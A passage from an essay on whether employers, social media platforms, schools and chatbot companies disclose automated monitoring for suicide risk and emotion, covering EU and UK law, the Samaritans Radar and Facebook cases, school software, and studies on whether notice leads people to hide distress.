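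According to the law firm Kliemt, Bărbulescu's employer had circulated a notice to staff weeks earlier about an employee it had dismissed partly for private internet use. Bărbulescu could tell from the notice that private use was risky, but not that the company might read his messages.

In 2016 a panel of seven judges at the European Court of Human Rights found the monitoring reasonable. The following year the court's Grand Chamber disagreed by eleven votes to six, holding that Romania's courts had failed to protect the employee's right to private life and correspondence (*Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

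In the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a set of questions and answers, the court lists what national authorities should examine in such cases. If Ruth's employer wanted to scan staff messages for suicide risk, they would ask:

- Did the employer tell her in advance, and clearly, what kind of monitoring it might carry out?
- How far does the monitoring go? Does it cover the content of messages or only their flow, all messages or some, and for how long? How many people see the results?
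- Does the employer have a legitimate reason, and one strong enough to justify reading content?
- Could it achieve the same aim less intrusively?
- What happens to Ruth as a result, and does the employer use the results only for its stated aim?
- Do safeguards prevent the employer from reading content without having warned her?

Only the first and last questions are mainly about notice. In *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017), the law firm Ropes & Gray concluded that neither a monitoring policy nor prior notice is sufficient, because the monitoring must also be proportionate. Preventing suicide is a strong reason to monitor, but Ruth's employer could offer confidential counselling without reading anyone's messages, so it would have to explain why that was not enough. If her manager later used a flag to deny her a promotion, the monitoring would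 also fail the fifth question.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar approach. When it published its guidance on monitoring workers (ICO, 2023), its deputy commissioner said that business interests must never come before workers' privacy. According to Professional Security's summary, *ICO on workplace monitoring*, employers should explain the nature and extent of monitoring and the reasons for it in plain terms, and use the least intrusive means. They must assess the risks before any monitoring likely to seriously threaten workers' rights, and they can justify covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances.

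The ICO also notes in *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* that workers base their expectations of privacy on practice as well as policy, and the two may differ. If Ruth's employer has never read staff chats, a clause in an old handbook will not lead her to expect it to start.

Regulators were applying these principles to emotion recognition before the AI Act. In a 2022 case described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotion in the voices of staff and customers. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and said the bank had to weigh employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable.

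### The ban and its narrow exception

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act goes further and bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for workers who have been told about the system or have consented to it. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. An employer that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with New York's $3,000.

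*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interprets "workplace" broadly, to include job applicants, contractors and volunteers. Like the Act's notice rule, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The Commission's interpretation isn't binding, but employers are likely to follow it until a court rules otherwise.

The Commission reads the exception to the ban narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. Even for a permitted purpose, the employer must show that it needs the system and that nothing less intrusive would work. It must limit how long it uses the system and how many people it monitors, and it can't reuse the data for anything else. It must also give the notice Article 50(3) requires, so at work this notice matters mainly in the few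 cases the ban allows.

An employer generally can't use a device that measures workers' anxiety from their stress levels. It may use one if high stress would create a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery, but it can't use the readings to judge the person's performance.

### Three tools under the ban

A fatigue sensor in a lorry uses a camera to watch the driver's eyes and sounds an alarm if she seems to be falling asleep. Because fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the EU AI Act, neither the ban nor the notice rule applies. The driver hears each alarm, but she must rely on data protection law to find out whether her manager receives a record of them. If the supplier adds a feature that detects anger, the ban applies to that feature unless the employer meets the strict conditions for the safety exception.

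An employer might analyse voices in video meetings to offer time off to people who sound exhausted or low. Its motives may be good, but the Commission states that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. A court may have to reconcile this with the Commission's view that identifying sickness is not emotion recognition.

An employer might instead argue that its tool protects life by detecting suicide risk. That argument is stronger, but the limits on time and scale would probably rule out software that listened to every employee all year. It is also unclear whether the ban covers suicidal intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, while the ban mentions only emotions.

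An employer can't use a call-centre tool to track its staff's anger, but it can use one to score customers' anger, for example to help staff cope with hostile calls. The tool has to separate the two voices because both are on the same call. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for a worker's own training if the results do not reach human resources staff and can't affect her assessment or promotion. A worker can't easily check this, so the employer should tell her who receives her scores and how long it keeps them.

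Like the notice rule, the ban would not apply if the employer looked for signs of burnout in the text of staff emails. The GDPR and the Bărbulescu criteria would still restrict this monitoring, but they must be applied case by case.

Workers for delivery and ride-hailing apps have broader protection than other workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bars these platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers what a courier types to the app as well as how she sounds. Extending it to all employers would remove the odd distinction between monitoring an employee's voice and monitoring her emails.

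### How workers respond to emotion monitoring

The interviews by Roemmich and colleagues show how monitoring can change the behaviour it measures. A customer service worker described software that listened to her calls and prompted her to smile more when she did not sound cheerful enough. A teacher whose employer analysed her remote lessons said she had to control her face and lower her voice to avoid seeming stressed. Her employer used the results to coach teachers and warned that those who did not express themselves the right way might not be rehired.

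Another interviewee, a healthcare aide, described a pregnant colleague whose employer asked her about negative emotions the software had detected. The colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. Telling someone that software has detected her distress can be helpful when a chatbot offers a helpline, but coming from an employer it can feel like a demand for an explanation.

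These accounts come from a small group recruited through Reddit, Facebook and a survey service. The researchers relied on workers' own reports that their employers used such software, and the other nine interviewees imagined how they would react. The study therefore shows that these experiences can happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, gives some idea of how widely people share these concerns. It analysed written answers from 395 US adults, 289 of them from a sample designed to represent the population. The researchers added another 106 participants who were people of colour, were transgender or non-binary, or had experienced mental illness.

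| What respondents wrote | Share |
|---|---|
| They saw no benefit to themselves | 32% |
| The system might make mistakes about them | 36% |
| It might detect health problems early | 15.9% |
| They would change their behaviour or feelings to suit it | 7.6% |
| They would refuse it, for example by quitting | 3.5% |

The 7.6% figure probably understates how many people would put on an act, because the survey didn't ask about this directly and these respondents raised it themselves. One wrote that she would fake a smile because she did not want her employer to know her mental state. A disabled respondent expected to spend "a massive amount of energy" hiding natural behaviour, even when alone in an office, and to get less work done. But most respondents were imagining a system they had never used, and some might stop thinking about it after a few weeks.

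Before writing their answers, the respondents had rated 28 scenarios whose purposes might all sound beneficial, such as diagnosing mental illness earlier. That may have made them more favourable to the technology, yet almost a third still saw no benefit. Some of the others thought it could help if their employer used it to support them, but their doubts were often about the employer as much as the software.

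Faked cheerfulness is a particular problem for safety monitoring because the tool would record distressed workers as fine. Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid this for a while, but workers couldn't then protect themselves from an employer who can dismiss them. Limiting what the employer can learn would give workers less reason to pretend. Chatbot companies can't dismiss their users, so these results don't show how many people would hide distress from a chatbot.

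Knowing about the monitoring can itself also be distressing. The University of Michigan School of Information quotes a participant with several health conditions who expected that knowing they were being analysed would harm their mental health. A better-worded notice would not solve that problem, which is one reason to prefer banning tools that offer workers little benefit.

### Wellbeing chatbots supplied by employers

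Suppose Ruth's employer gives its staff a wellbeing chatbot, and she types that she can't see the point of going on. The EU ban doesn't cover her typed words. In New York, the general monitoring notice she acknowledged on her first day may cover her use of the chatbot on a work computer. So she could have received every notice the monitoring laws require and still not know whether her manager will hear about the message.

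Who can see an employee's emotional data depends on how the employer and supplier set up the product. Roemmich and colleagues describe workplace emotion systems that make data available to supervisors and department heads. Other systems are used in security programmes to find employees who might be a threat, with tighter limits on who can see the results. A wellbeing chatbot could send its flags to supervisors, a security team, an outside counsellor or nobody. If Ruth uses a general chatbot through a work account, she would lose Trusted Contact, which can alert her sister, and her employer may be able to read the conversation.

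The false positives described in the first section would be more damaging at work. In a company of 2,000 people, the illustrative classifier would flag about 23, of whom about 20 would not be at risk. A reviewer at an AI company will probably never meet the people whose messages she reads, but a human resources manager may soon decide whether to promote an employee who was flagged. The manager may also feel obliged to act on a flag in case the company is later accused of negligence.

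Employers often prefer to receive only totals, which are safer but can still identify people. If a manager with a team of five learns that one member showed signs of suicide risk, she may well guess who it was. The supplier should withhold totals for small groups and tell staff the minimum group size it uses.

Existing law gives Ruth some protection. Under the GDPR, her employer would struggle to rely on her consent to process a flag about her mental health, because she may not feel free to refuse. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally limits employers' questions about a current employee's health to those that are job-related and necessary for the business. Employers may run voluntary health programmes, but must keep the medical information they collect through them confidential. How these rules apply to a chatbot's guess about someone's mood is less clear.

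The simplest solution is for employers to pay for these tools without receiving any flags about individuals. The first screen, shown before the employee types anything, could then state: "Your employer can't read this conversation or find out that you used this service. If your life seems to be in danger, we may contact emergency services." The supplier would have to ensure that both sentences were true, including for bills, login records and any later request from the employer. An employer that insists on receiving flags should use the same screen to list the job title of each person who will see them.

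## Social media and schools: scanning for suicide risk

Facebook began scanning posts for suicide risk in 2017, and many American schools now scan their students' homework, searches and messages. Neither usually asks for separate consent. Social media platforms have well-developed ways of explaining their decisions to users, but these mostly cover deleted posts and closed accounts, not calls to the police.

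### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014, the helpline charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a tool that monitored people on Twitter without telling them. Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up, and Radar then searched the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed for signs of distress. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* gives "need someone to talk to" as one of the phrases it looked for. When Radar found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. At the launch, Samaritans described this as a second chance to see a worrying tweet from a friend.

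Subscribers to Samaritans Radar had agreed to the monitoring, but the people they followed had not. By 2 November, 3,000 subscribers had brought about 1.64 million accounts under monitoring, or nearly 550 each, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* explains that organisations, and later individuals, could opt out by sending Samaritans a direct message. This helped only those who had heard of Radar. The press published some of the trigger phrases, but a person whose tweets matched them might not know they were being monitored.

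Samaritans argued that its Radar app did not raise privacy issues because the tweets were public. But someone who tweets at three in the morning to a few dozen followers, most of them asleep, can expect very few people to see the tweet. Radar would have picked it out and sent it to any subscriber who followed that person. Critics pointed out that the subscriber might be a stalker or a bully, who would learn when the person was most vulnerable.

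Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. In its account of the suspension, Samaritans lists the lack of notice and consent, the risk from bullies, and the concern that struggling people would start to censor their tweets.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sent Samaritans its conclusions that December. A blogger obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and published it in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). EDRi's *Samaritans RADAR monitors tweets* (2014) reports that Samaritans had claimed it was not legally responsible for the data and that, if it was, the need to protect lives would probably exempt it. The ICO held that Samaritans was responsible because it had decided what the app was for and how it worked. The charity had also stored flagged tweets and a count of flags for each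 person.

The ICO didn't accept that public tweets could be used for any purpose. It said people would not reasonably expect their tweets to trigger an email from Samaritans suggesting they were having a tough time, and that such an email carried more weight than the original tweet. It also questioned whether a system with so many false positives could be fair, citing media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law, which is milder than the blog's headline that Radar "failed to comply". The ICO knew of no complaints showing that anyone had suffered harm in the few days the app was running.

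The same reasoning applies more strongly to chatbots. If people are entitled to know that someone is analysing their public tweets for distress, they seem entitled to know at least as much about the analysis of their private conversations.

### How Facebook's system worked

Facebook users could already report posts that worried them. In March 2017, the company began testing software in the United States that looked for such posts itself, and that November it started extending the system to other countries. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, describes the process:

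1. Classifiers score a post and the comments beneath it by how closely they resemble earlier confirmed cases. Comments asking where the person is suggest more urgency than general offers of support.
2. A further model combines these scores with other details, such as the time and day of the post, and decides whether to flag it.
3. A trained reviewer reads the flagged post and, if the author seems to be at risk, Facebook shows her helpline numbers and suggests that she contact a friend.
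4. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may ask the local emergency services for a wellness check, a visit to find out whether someone is safe.

Early versions of the classifier flagged too many jokes, such as pupils' complaints that their homework made them want to kill themselves. The engineers improved it by training it on posts that other users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless.

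Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported more than 100 wellness checks in one month prompted by Facebook's software. Card put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, said there had been 3,500 reports in the past year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). The last two figures are far apart for dates two months apart, so Facebook may have been counting different things.

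None of these figures shows how many of the people were in danger, and Facebook may not have known. The law professor Marks reports in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* that a spokeswoman said the company usually did not learn the outcome of a wellness check because emergency services kept it confidential.

### Why Europe was different

Facebook excluded the EU from its suicide prevention AI in 2017 and would not confirm why, according to VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe*. A lawyer told VICE that European law would require users' explicit consent because the software drew conclusions about their health. *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) describes the system as banned in the EU, but cites a newspaper for this.

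Later events suggest a negotiated limit more than a ban. In November 2020, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020) that Facebook and Instagram would start using some of the technology in the EU. The software could make posts about suicide less visible and delete those it rated very likely to break the rules, but it could not send them to human reviewers. It could therefore hide a distressed person's post without alerting anyone who might help, unless another user reported it. Mosseri regarded this as a serious gap. He wrote that in the United States the software had detected more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020.

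Meta (formerly Facebook) began sending detected posts to reviewers in Britain in April 2022, after talks with the UK's health department and the ICO. It was then still negotiating with its main EU regulator. As of June 2026, Meta says on its suicide prevention page that it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries" but does not list them, so a user in France can't tell from this whether France is included.

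### What the critics wanted Facebook to disclose

Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, argued in 2019 that Facebook should follow the standards of medical research, including outside review and informed consent. According to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*, Torous doubted that the average user knew about the screening. Davis replied that Facebook was committed to being more transparent. The company also said it was not collecting health data, because the software looked for posts expressing suicidal thoughts and did not measure anyone's overall risk.

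That describes the classifier fairly but, as with chatbot flags, not the reviewer's later decision about the person.

Facebook announced the system publicly, but a post on a company news site is a poor way to reach ordinary users. Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* reported that users couldn't opt out.

Marks made the most detailed case against the system. Facebook had no medical records and trained its software on users' reports and reviewers' decisions, so the software might have learned to predict what reviewers found worrying rather than who would attempt suicide. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a review of similar models, warns that a model that recognises language about suicide should not be treated as predicting an attempt.

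Marks also worried about what a mistaken flag could lead to. In Ohio, police detained a woman after a warning from Facebook, although she denied having suicidal thoughts, and told her they would take her to hospital against her will if she did not cooperate. Marks described several other wellness checks and crisis calls in which police shot people or arrived with guns drawn, but none of those began with Facebook's software. He also pointed out that attempted suicide was then a crime in some countries where Facebook used the system, so a call meant to help someone could expose that person to prosecution.

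Marks suggested that companies explain their methods, offer a clear way to opt out and delete predictions, and prefer referrals to counselling over police visits. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, replied that regulating Facebook's system like medicine would be "misguided and alarmist". He has a point that a slow approval process could delay a tool that helps people, but Facebook could have told users about the tool on the first day without such a process.

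An opt-out is harder to judge, because some of the people most at risk might use it. On a social network, though, friends could still report a post by a user who had opted out of the software. She would be choosing to rely on people who know her, which is reasonable as long as she understands that.

### Meta's practice in 2026

On its suicide prevention page, Meta still describes much the same sequence and, in general terms, what the software looks for ("phrases and comments of concern"). It gives no number of wellness checks, no accuracy figures and no way to opt out, and it does not promise to tell users when it has called someone about them.

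Meta also allows people to discuss their own experience of suicide or self-harm but tries not to recommend those posts to others. This makes the posts less visible, whereas Radar made them more visible, but in both cases the person posting may not know. Ruth could think her friends ignored her post out of lack of interest, when fewer of them may have seen it.

Monitoring is also spreading to searches and chatbot conversations. Instagram's search alerts to parents have been available worldwide since August 2026, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). In July, Meta announced alerts about teenagers' chats with Meta AI and said in the same release that it was building ways to alert emergency services when someone appeared to be at imminent risk of suicide. People who accepted that staff might check a public post have not necessarily accepted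 that staff might act on a chatbot conversation, so Meta should disclose that possibility separately.

### School software

Gaggle, an American company, scans the documents, emails and chats in pupils' school accounts. Its staff check flagged material before alerting the school, and if nobody at the school answers an urgent call, they may ask the police to visit the pupil. GoGuardian's Beacon looks for signs of suicide risk in what pupils search for and write online. Cinnamon Bloss and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies in 2025. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, but only six described a team of human reviewers.

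Schools may tell pupils and parents little about scanning for suicide risk. The Children's Internet Protection Act requires US schools that receive certain federal funding to adopt an internet safety policy that includes monitoring pupils' online activity. Schools must give public notice and hold a meeting about the policy, but the Act does not require them to tell each family which signs the software looks for, who receives the alerts or when the police might come. A parent who signs a form for a school laptop could easily assume that "monitoring" means blocking pornography.

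In 2025 the Associated Press reported that in Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The software flagged one student's work on a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The alerts also covered matters such as nudity and violence, so they don't show how accurate Gaggle is on suicide alone. But the false alarms reached the school despite the company's human review.

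The consequences can be severe. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke about killing people that she made in an online chat with classmates. Her mother said that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment". In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases, about one for every seven alerts, in which authorities had a pupil examined under a state law that allows involuntary psychiatric assessment. Some of those pupils may have needed urgent care, but the figures don't show how many.

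Monitoring software can mistake creative writing for a sign of danger, just as a chatbot might with a novelist. The New York Times reported in 2024 that police in Missouri had woken a 17-year-old girl in the middle of the night because monitoring software had flagged a poem she had written years earlier.

Flags can also reach people who were never meant to see them. Reporters from the Associated Press and The Seattle Times requested records about the monitoring in Vancouver, Washington, and accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. A notice that names only "school officials" as readers would not have prepared those students for this, although no notice can make up for poor security.

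Students who know about the monitoring seem to change what they write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, about six in ten students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because of monitoring, and eight in ten agreed that they were more careful about what they searched for. The question covered thoughts in general, so the result doesn't measure how many suicidal students stayed silent. In the group's 2022 survey, 44% of teachers reported that police had contacted at least one student because of monitoring.

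The evidence of benefit is weaker than the companies' publicity suggests. Gaggle has claimed to have saved thousands of lives, but no outside researcher has confirmed this, and a pupil who got help after an alert might have survived without it. In interviews for a 2023 report by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, some school staff described at-risk pupils whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. These accounts are credible evidence in the software's favour, but the RAND researchers found no study that had thoroughly examined how such programmes affect youth suicide.

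A school can tell parents that staff have sometimes found pupils in distress through the software, but without better evidence it can't honestly claim that the software saves lives. It can also tell them how many alerts it received last year, how many were false alarms and how often the police became involved. At least one district, Lawrence, already had some of this information, but it took a public records request to get it.

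### How platforms explain moderation

Platforms usually publish rules about what users may post, notify users when they enforce a rule against them, and let them appeal. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires much of this. Under Article 14, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions how they moderate content, including their use of algorithms and human review.

Article 17 requires a platform to give a user a "statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes her content, or suspends her account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The platform must state what it did, the facts behind the decision, the rule it applied and how she can challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether automated software found the content or helped to make the decision, but it does not have to reveal the software's threshold.

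These duties concern restrictions. When a platform asks the police to check on a user, it hasn't restricted anything she posted, so the Act treats the two events very differently:

| What the user is owed | Platform removes her post | Platform sends the police to check on her |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Yes, by the time the removal takes effect | No express duty |
| Whether software found the post | Yes | No express duty |
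| The rule or reason | Yes | No express duty |
| A way to challenge the decision | Yes, free of charge for at least six months | None under the Act |

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user whose post is removed is entitled to a fuller explanation than one whom police visit after a platform flags her as a suicide risk. Article 18 requires platforms to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but it does not expressly require them to tell the user. She may be able to learn some of the facts, but only if she requests her data under the GDPR.

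Legislators could extend the statement of reasons to escalations and allow it to be delayed on the same terms as a notice of a police referral. Its contents would need few changes, though the platform should also state whether a person reviewed the post. Chatbots would need their own rule, because an Act written for services that store and share users' posts may not cover a private conversation with software.

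### Secrecy about detection

Platforms generally publish what they prohibit but not how they detect it. This secrecy makes sense against spammers, who make money from each message that gets through, run many accounts and can test small changes until something works. A published threshold would soon be useless against them. For the same reason, Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the statement of reasons.

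Davis gave a similar reason for withholding details about Facebook's suicide detection, telling NPR that too much information could allow people to "play games with the system". The concern has some basis, since a prankster might set off a false alarm or a harasser might send the police to someone else's home. A person planning violence also wants to avoid detection, so companies have better grounds for secrecy about how they detect threats to others than about how they detect suicide risk.

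Unlike a spammer, a person in distress is not running hundreds of accounts or testing the software for profit. If she wants to avoid a police visit, knowing that the company may call the police is enough to make her careful, and knowing the exact threshold would add little. Secrecy also doesn't prevent evasion, since some users already replace sensitive words with coded ones without having seen a platform's filters.

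She doesn't need the threshold to make an informed choice either, so keeping it secret does her little harm. But companies can use the same reason to withhold much more, and that does harm her. Marks had asked how accurate Facebook's system was and how many wellness checks turned out to be real emergencies. Neither answer would have helped anyone manipulate the system. If Facebook didn't know the outcomes, it could have said so publicly and published the share of flags that its reviewers dismissed.

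Two months before Davis gave that interview, Facebook had also published the broad signals its software used, and Meta still describes them in general terms. The company evidently thinks this much is safe to disclose. Schools could likewise tell pupils which subjects the software looks for and that it scans drafts and creative writing as well as messages.

A company can reasonably withhold a detail if knowing it would help someone reword a message to escape detection or trigger a false alarm. Error rates, the number of police visits, the training of reviewers and the way to appeal would not help anyone do either, and users have a good claim to know them.

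## Whether disclosure leads people at risk to hide

Some people may hide their distress if they are told about safety monitoring, even when the notice doesn't help anyone evade it. This is the most serious objection to disclosure. Someone who hides her distress gets no helpline number or call from her sister, and she may also lose the relief of talking.

People often report things on a screen that they won't tell an interviewer. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. If a company announces that staff may read conversations and contact others, users at risk may become as guarded with the chatbot as they would be with an interviewer.

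The people who stop talking about their distress may also be those who most need the monitoring. Anyone who has been hospitalized against her will has a strong reason to avoid going back. A notice that deterred only 5% of at-risk users from speaking openly would do far more harm than that figure suggests if the 5% included many of those who later attempt suicide. Their families could fairly ask whether the notice had benefited other users enough to justify the loss.

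### What each kind of knowledge changes

Ruth could learn that monitoring exists, what it can lead to, or what triggers it, and each would affect her differently.

A user who learns only that the company scans chats for signs of danger has to guess what happens when it finds them. She may imagine police coming to her house, when the usual result is a helpline number. A notice that mentions only the monitoring could therefore frighten her more than one that also explains what follows.

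Telling users what happens when the system detects risk can make them more or less open, depending on whether they had expected something worse or better. Disclosure would reassure someone who thinks any mention of suicide leads to hospital, but alarm someone who thought nobody could read her chats.

Trigger details mainly affect how well Ruth can hide her distress. Knowing the exact threshold gives her no new reason to hide it, but if she already has one, it could let her keep talking without setting off the system. A company can therefore accept the objection to publishing trigger details and still publish the consequences of setting off the system. Evidence is needed to determine whether publishing those consequences makes people hide.

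Researchers who monitor suicidal people by phone also have to decide how much to disclose. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, surveyed a panel that included scientists, clinicians, legal experts and people who had lived with suicidal thoughts. The panel agreed strongly on nine things to tell participants before they consent, and less firmly that participants should know what monitoring and interventions might happen. Some members worried that it would be harder to intervene if participants knew the specifics.

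### Experiments with promises of confidentiality

In the most useful experiment, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 pupils at three Californian high schools. They randomly assigned each pupil to hear a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with limits, or did not mention it.

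Among pupils who heard the complete promise, 72% said they would go back to that doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard the promise with limits and 53% of those who heard no promise. Hearing either kind of promise also raised the share willing to discuss sensitive subjects, including mental health, from 39% to 46.5%.

Stating the limits therefore did ten percentage points worse than promising complete secrecy and nine points better than saying nothing. The nine-point advantage could be chance, since a simple calculation from the trial's figures gives a 95% interval from one point worse to 19 points better.

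A company whose staff may read conversations can't honestly promise complete secrecy, so it must choose between stating the limits and saying nothing. The trial doesn't support the objection when those are the options. However, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that many chatbot users wrongly believe health privacy law already protects their chats. For these users, saying nothing has the same effect as promising complete secrecy, and a notice might cause a drop close to the ten points. But the openness they showed without a notice would rest on a mistake that the company knew about and chose not to correct.

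Nowell and Spruill (1993), in *If It's Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed*, gave people different descriptions of confidentiality in therapy and asked how much they would disclose. Any mention of limits reduced their willingness, but a full description reduced it no more than a brief one. If chatbot users react the same way, a company that tells them about monitoring won't make them more open by keeping the description vague.

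People seem less willing to disclose when the limits on confidentiality are broader. Kremer and Gesten (1998), in *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients' Willingness to Self-Disclose*, compared therapy's standard limits with the reporting that managed care, a US system of insurance oversight, typically required. Clients and potential clients were less willing to disclose under the managed care rules. By analogy, a clause that lets a company share data to protect its property may deter people more than a narrow exception for saving a life.

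These experiments mostly asked people to predict their own behaviour. A thesis, *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure*, counted what young adolescents disclosed when asked sensitive questions. They disclosed most when assured of confidentiality and least when told their answers would not be confidential, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. *A Matter of Trust*, an article on treating minors, concludes that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make adolescents more willing to discuss sensitive topics.

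### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

People often conceal suicidal thoughts even in therapy. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites research in which 31% of patients had misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. *Non disclosing youth* surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional, and found that 39% had never told that professional about them. A company is therefore unlikely to get complete openness from users by not telling them about monitoring.

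Blanchard and Farber (2018), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even if they disclosed only mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if their therapist reduced or controlled the threat of hospitalisation.

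This result can support either side. If people hide suicidal thoughts because of what might happen, reminding them of it could make more of them hide. But many of these clients feared being hospitalised, which therapists rarely do in response to mild suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber recommend explaining clearly when hospitalisation happens, because clients may have an exaggerated idea of the consequences when they weigh the risks of speaking up.

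An explanation would probably not be enough for everyone, because those who wanted less threat of hospitalization were asking for a different response as well as better information. The study also included only people who had concealed their thoughts, so it can't show how many others spoke openly because a therapist had explained the limits.

Some people who seem to be hiding suicidal thoughts have none to reveal at the time. Richards (2019), in *Patient perceptions shed light on unexpected suicide attempts*, describes interviews with 26 people who attempted suicide within 60 days of telling a health service that they had no thoughts of self-harm. Some had not been having suicidal thoughts when asked. Others had kept quiet because they feared stigma, overreaction and loss of autonomy. No disclosure policy would have helped the first group, because there was nothing yet for monitoring to detect.

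People can also trust someone who they know may report them. In *Court-Mandated Patients' Perspectives on the Psychotherapist's Dual Loyalty Conflict*, patients whose therapists shared information with the authorities stressed the importance of knowing in advance under what circumstances this would happen, or of being asked first. But these patients already trusted their therapists, and others may have concluded from the same explanation that they could not trust theirs.

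### A study that explained its monitoring

The closest comparison to a chatbot with a full notice is Knorr and Ammerman's 2025 study, *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*. For 30 days, 94 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones three times a day. If a participant rated their thoughts above a set level, a researcher tried to call them within 12 hours to assess the risk.

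The researchers explained this beforehand, including the limits of confidentiality. They told participants that a survey answer alone would not bring emergency services and that nothing further would happen if they didn't pick up the phone.

Even so, of the 81 participants who later remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) had understated or denied them at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. Most of those who considered hiding their thoughts wanted to avoid the researchers' call. About half feared a visit from emergency services and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation, but no check-in led to either.

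This is the best evidence for the objection, since most people still hid something despite a careful explanation and a fairly mild response. It doesn't show that the explanation caused the hiding, though, because the study had no secretly monitored group for comparison. The first phone call would also have revealed any secret monitoring. Someone who hid something at least once in about 90 surveys may still have been honest in most of them. Almost all the participants reported suicidal thoughts at some point, on average in 43% of their surveys.

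The results are mixed on whether people in the most danger are the most likely to hide. Participants who reported suicidal thoughts more often were more likely to consider hiding them. But people who had attempted suicide were no more likely to hide than those who had not.

People may be more likely to understate their risk when researchers intervene more readily. Knorr and Ammerman cite an earlier study in which 22% of participants understated their suicidal intent to avoid a call. In their own study, 46% understated their suicidal thoughts, and they suspect that their lower threshold for phoning people contributed. The gap is only suggestive because one study asked about intent and the other about thoughts.

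Three months later, 43 participants described what would have made them more comfortable. Twenty-three said they would have felt fully comfortable only without certain safety procedures, such as the calls or a possible emergency visit. Six wanted more detail about the procedures, and three said that knowing someone would check on them had helped.

### Discovering surveillance and getting round moderation

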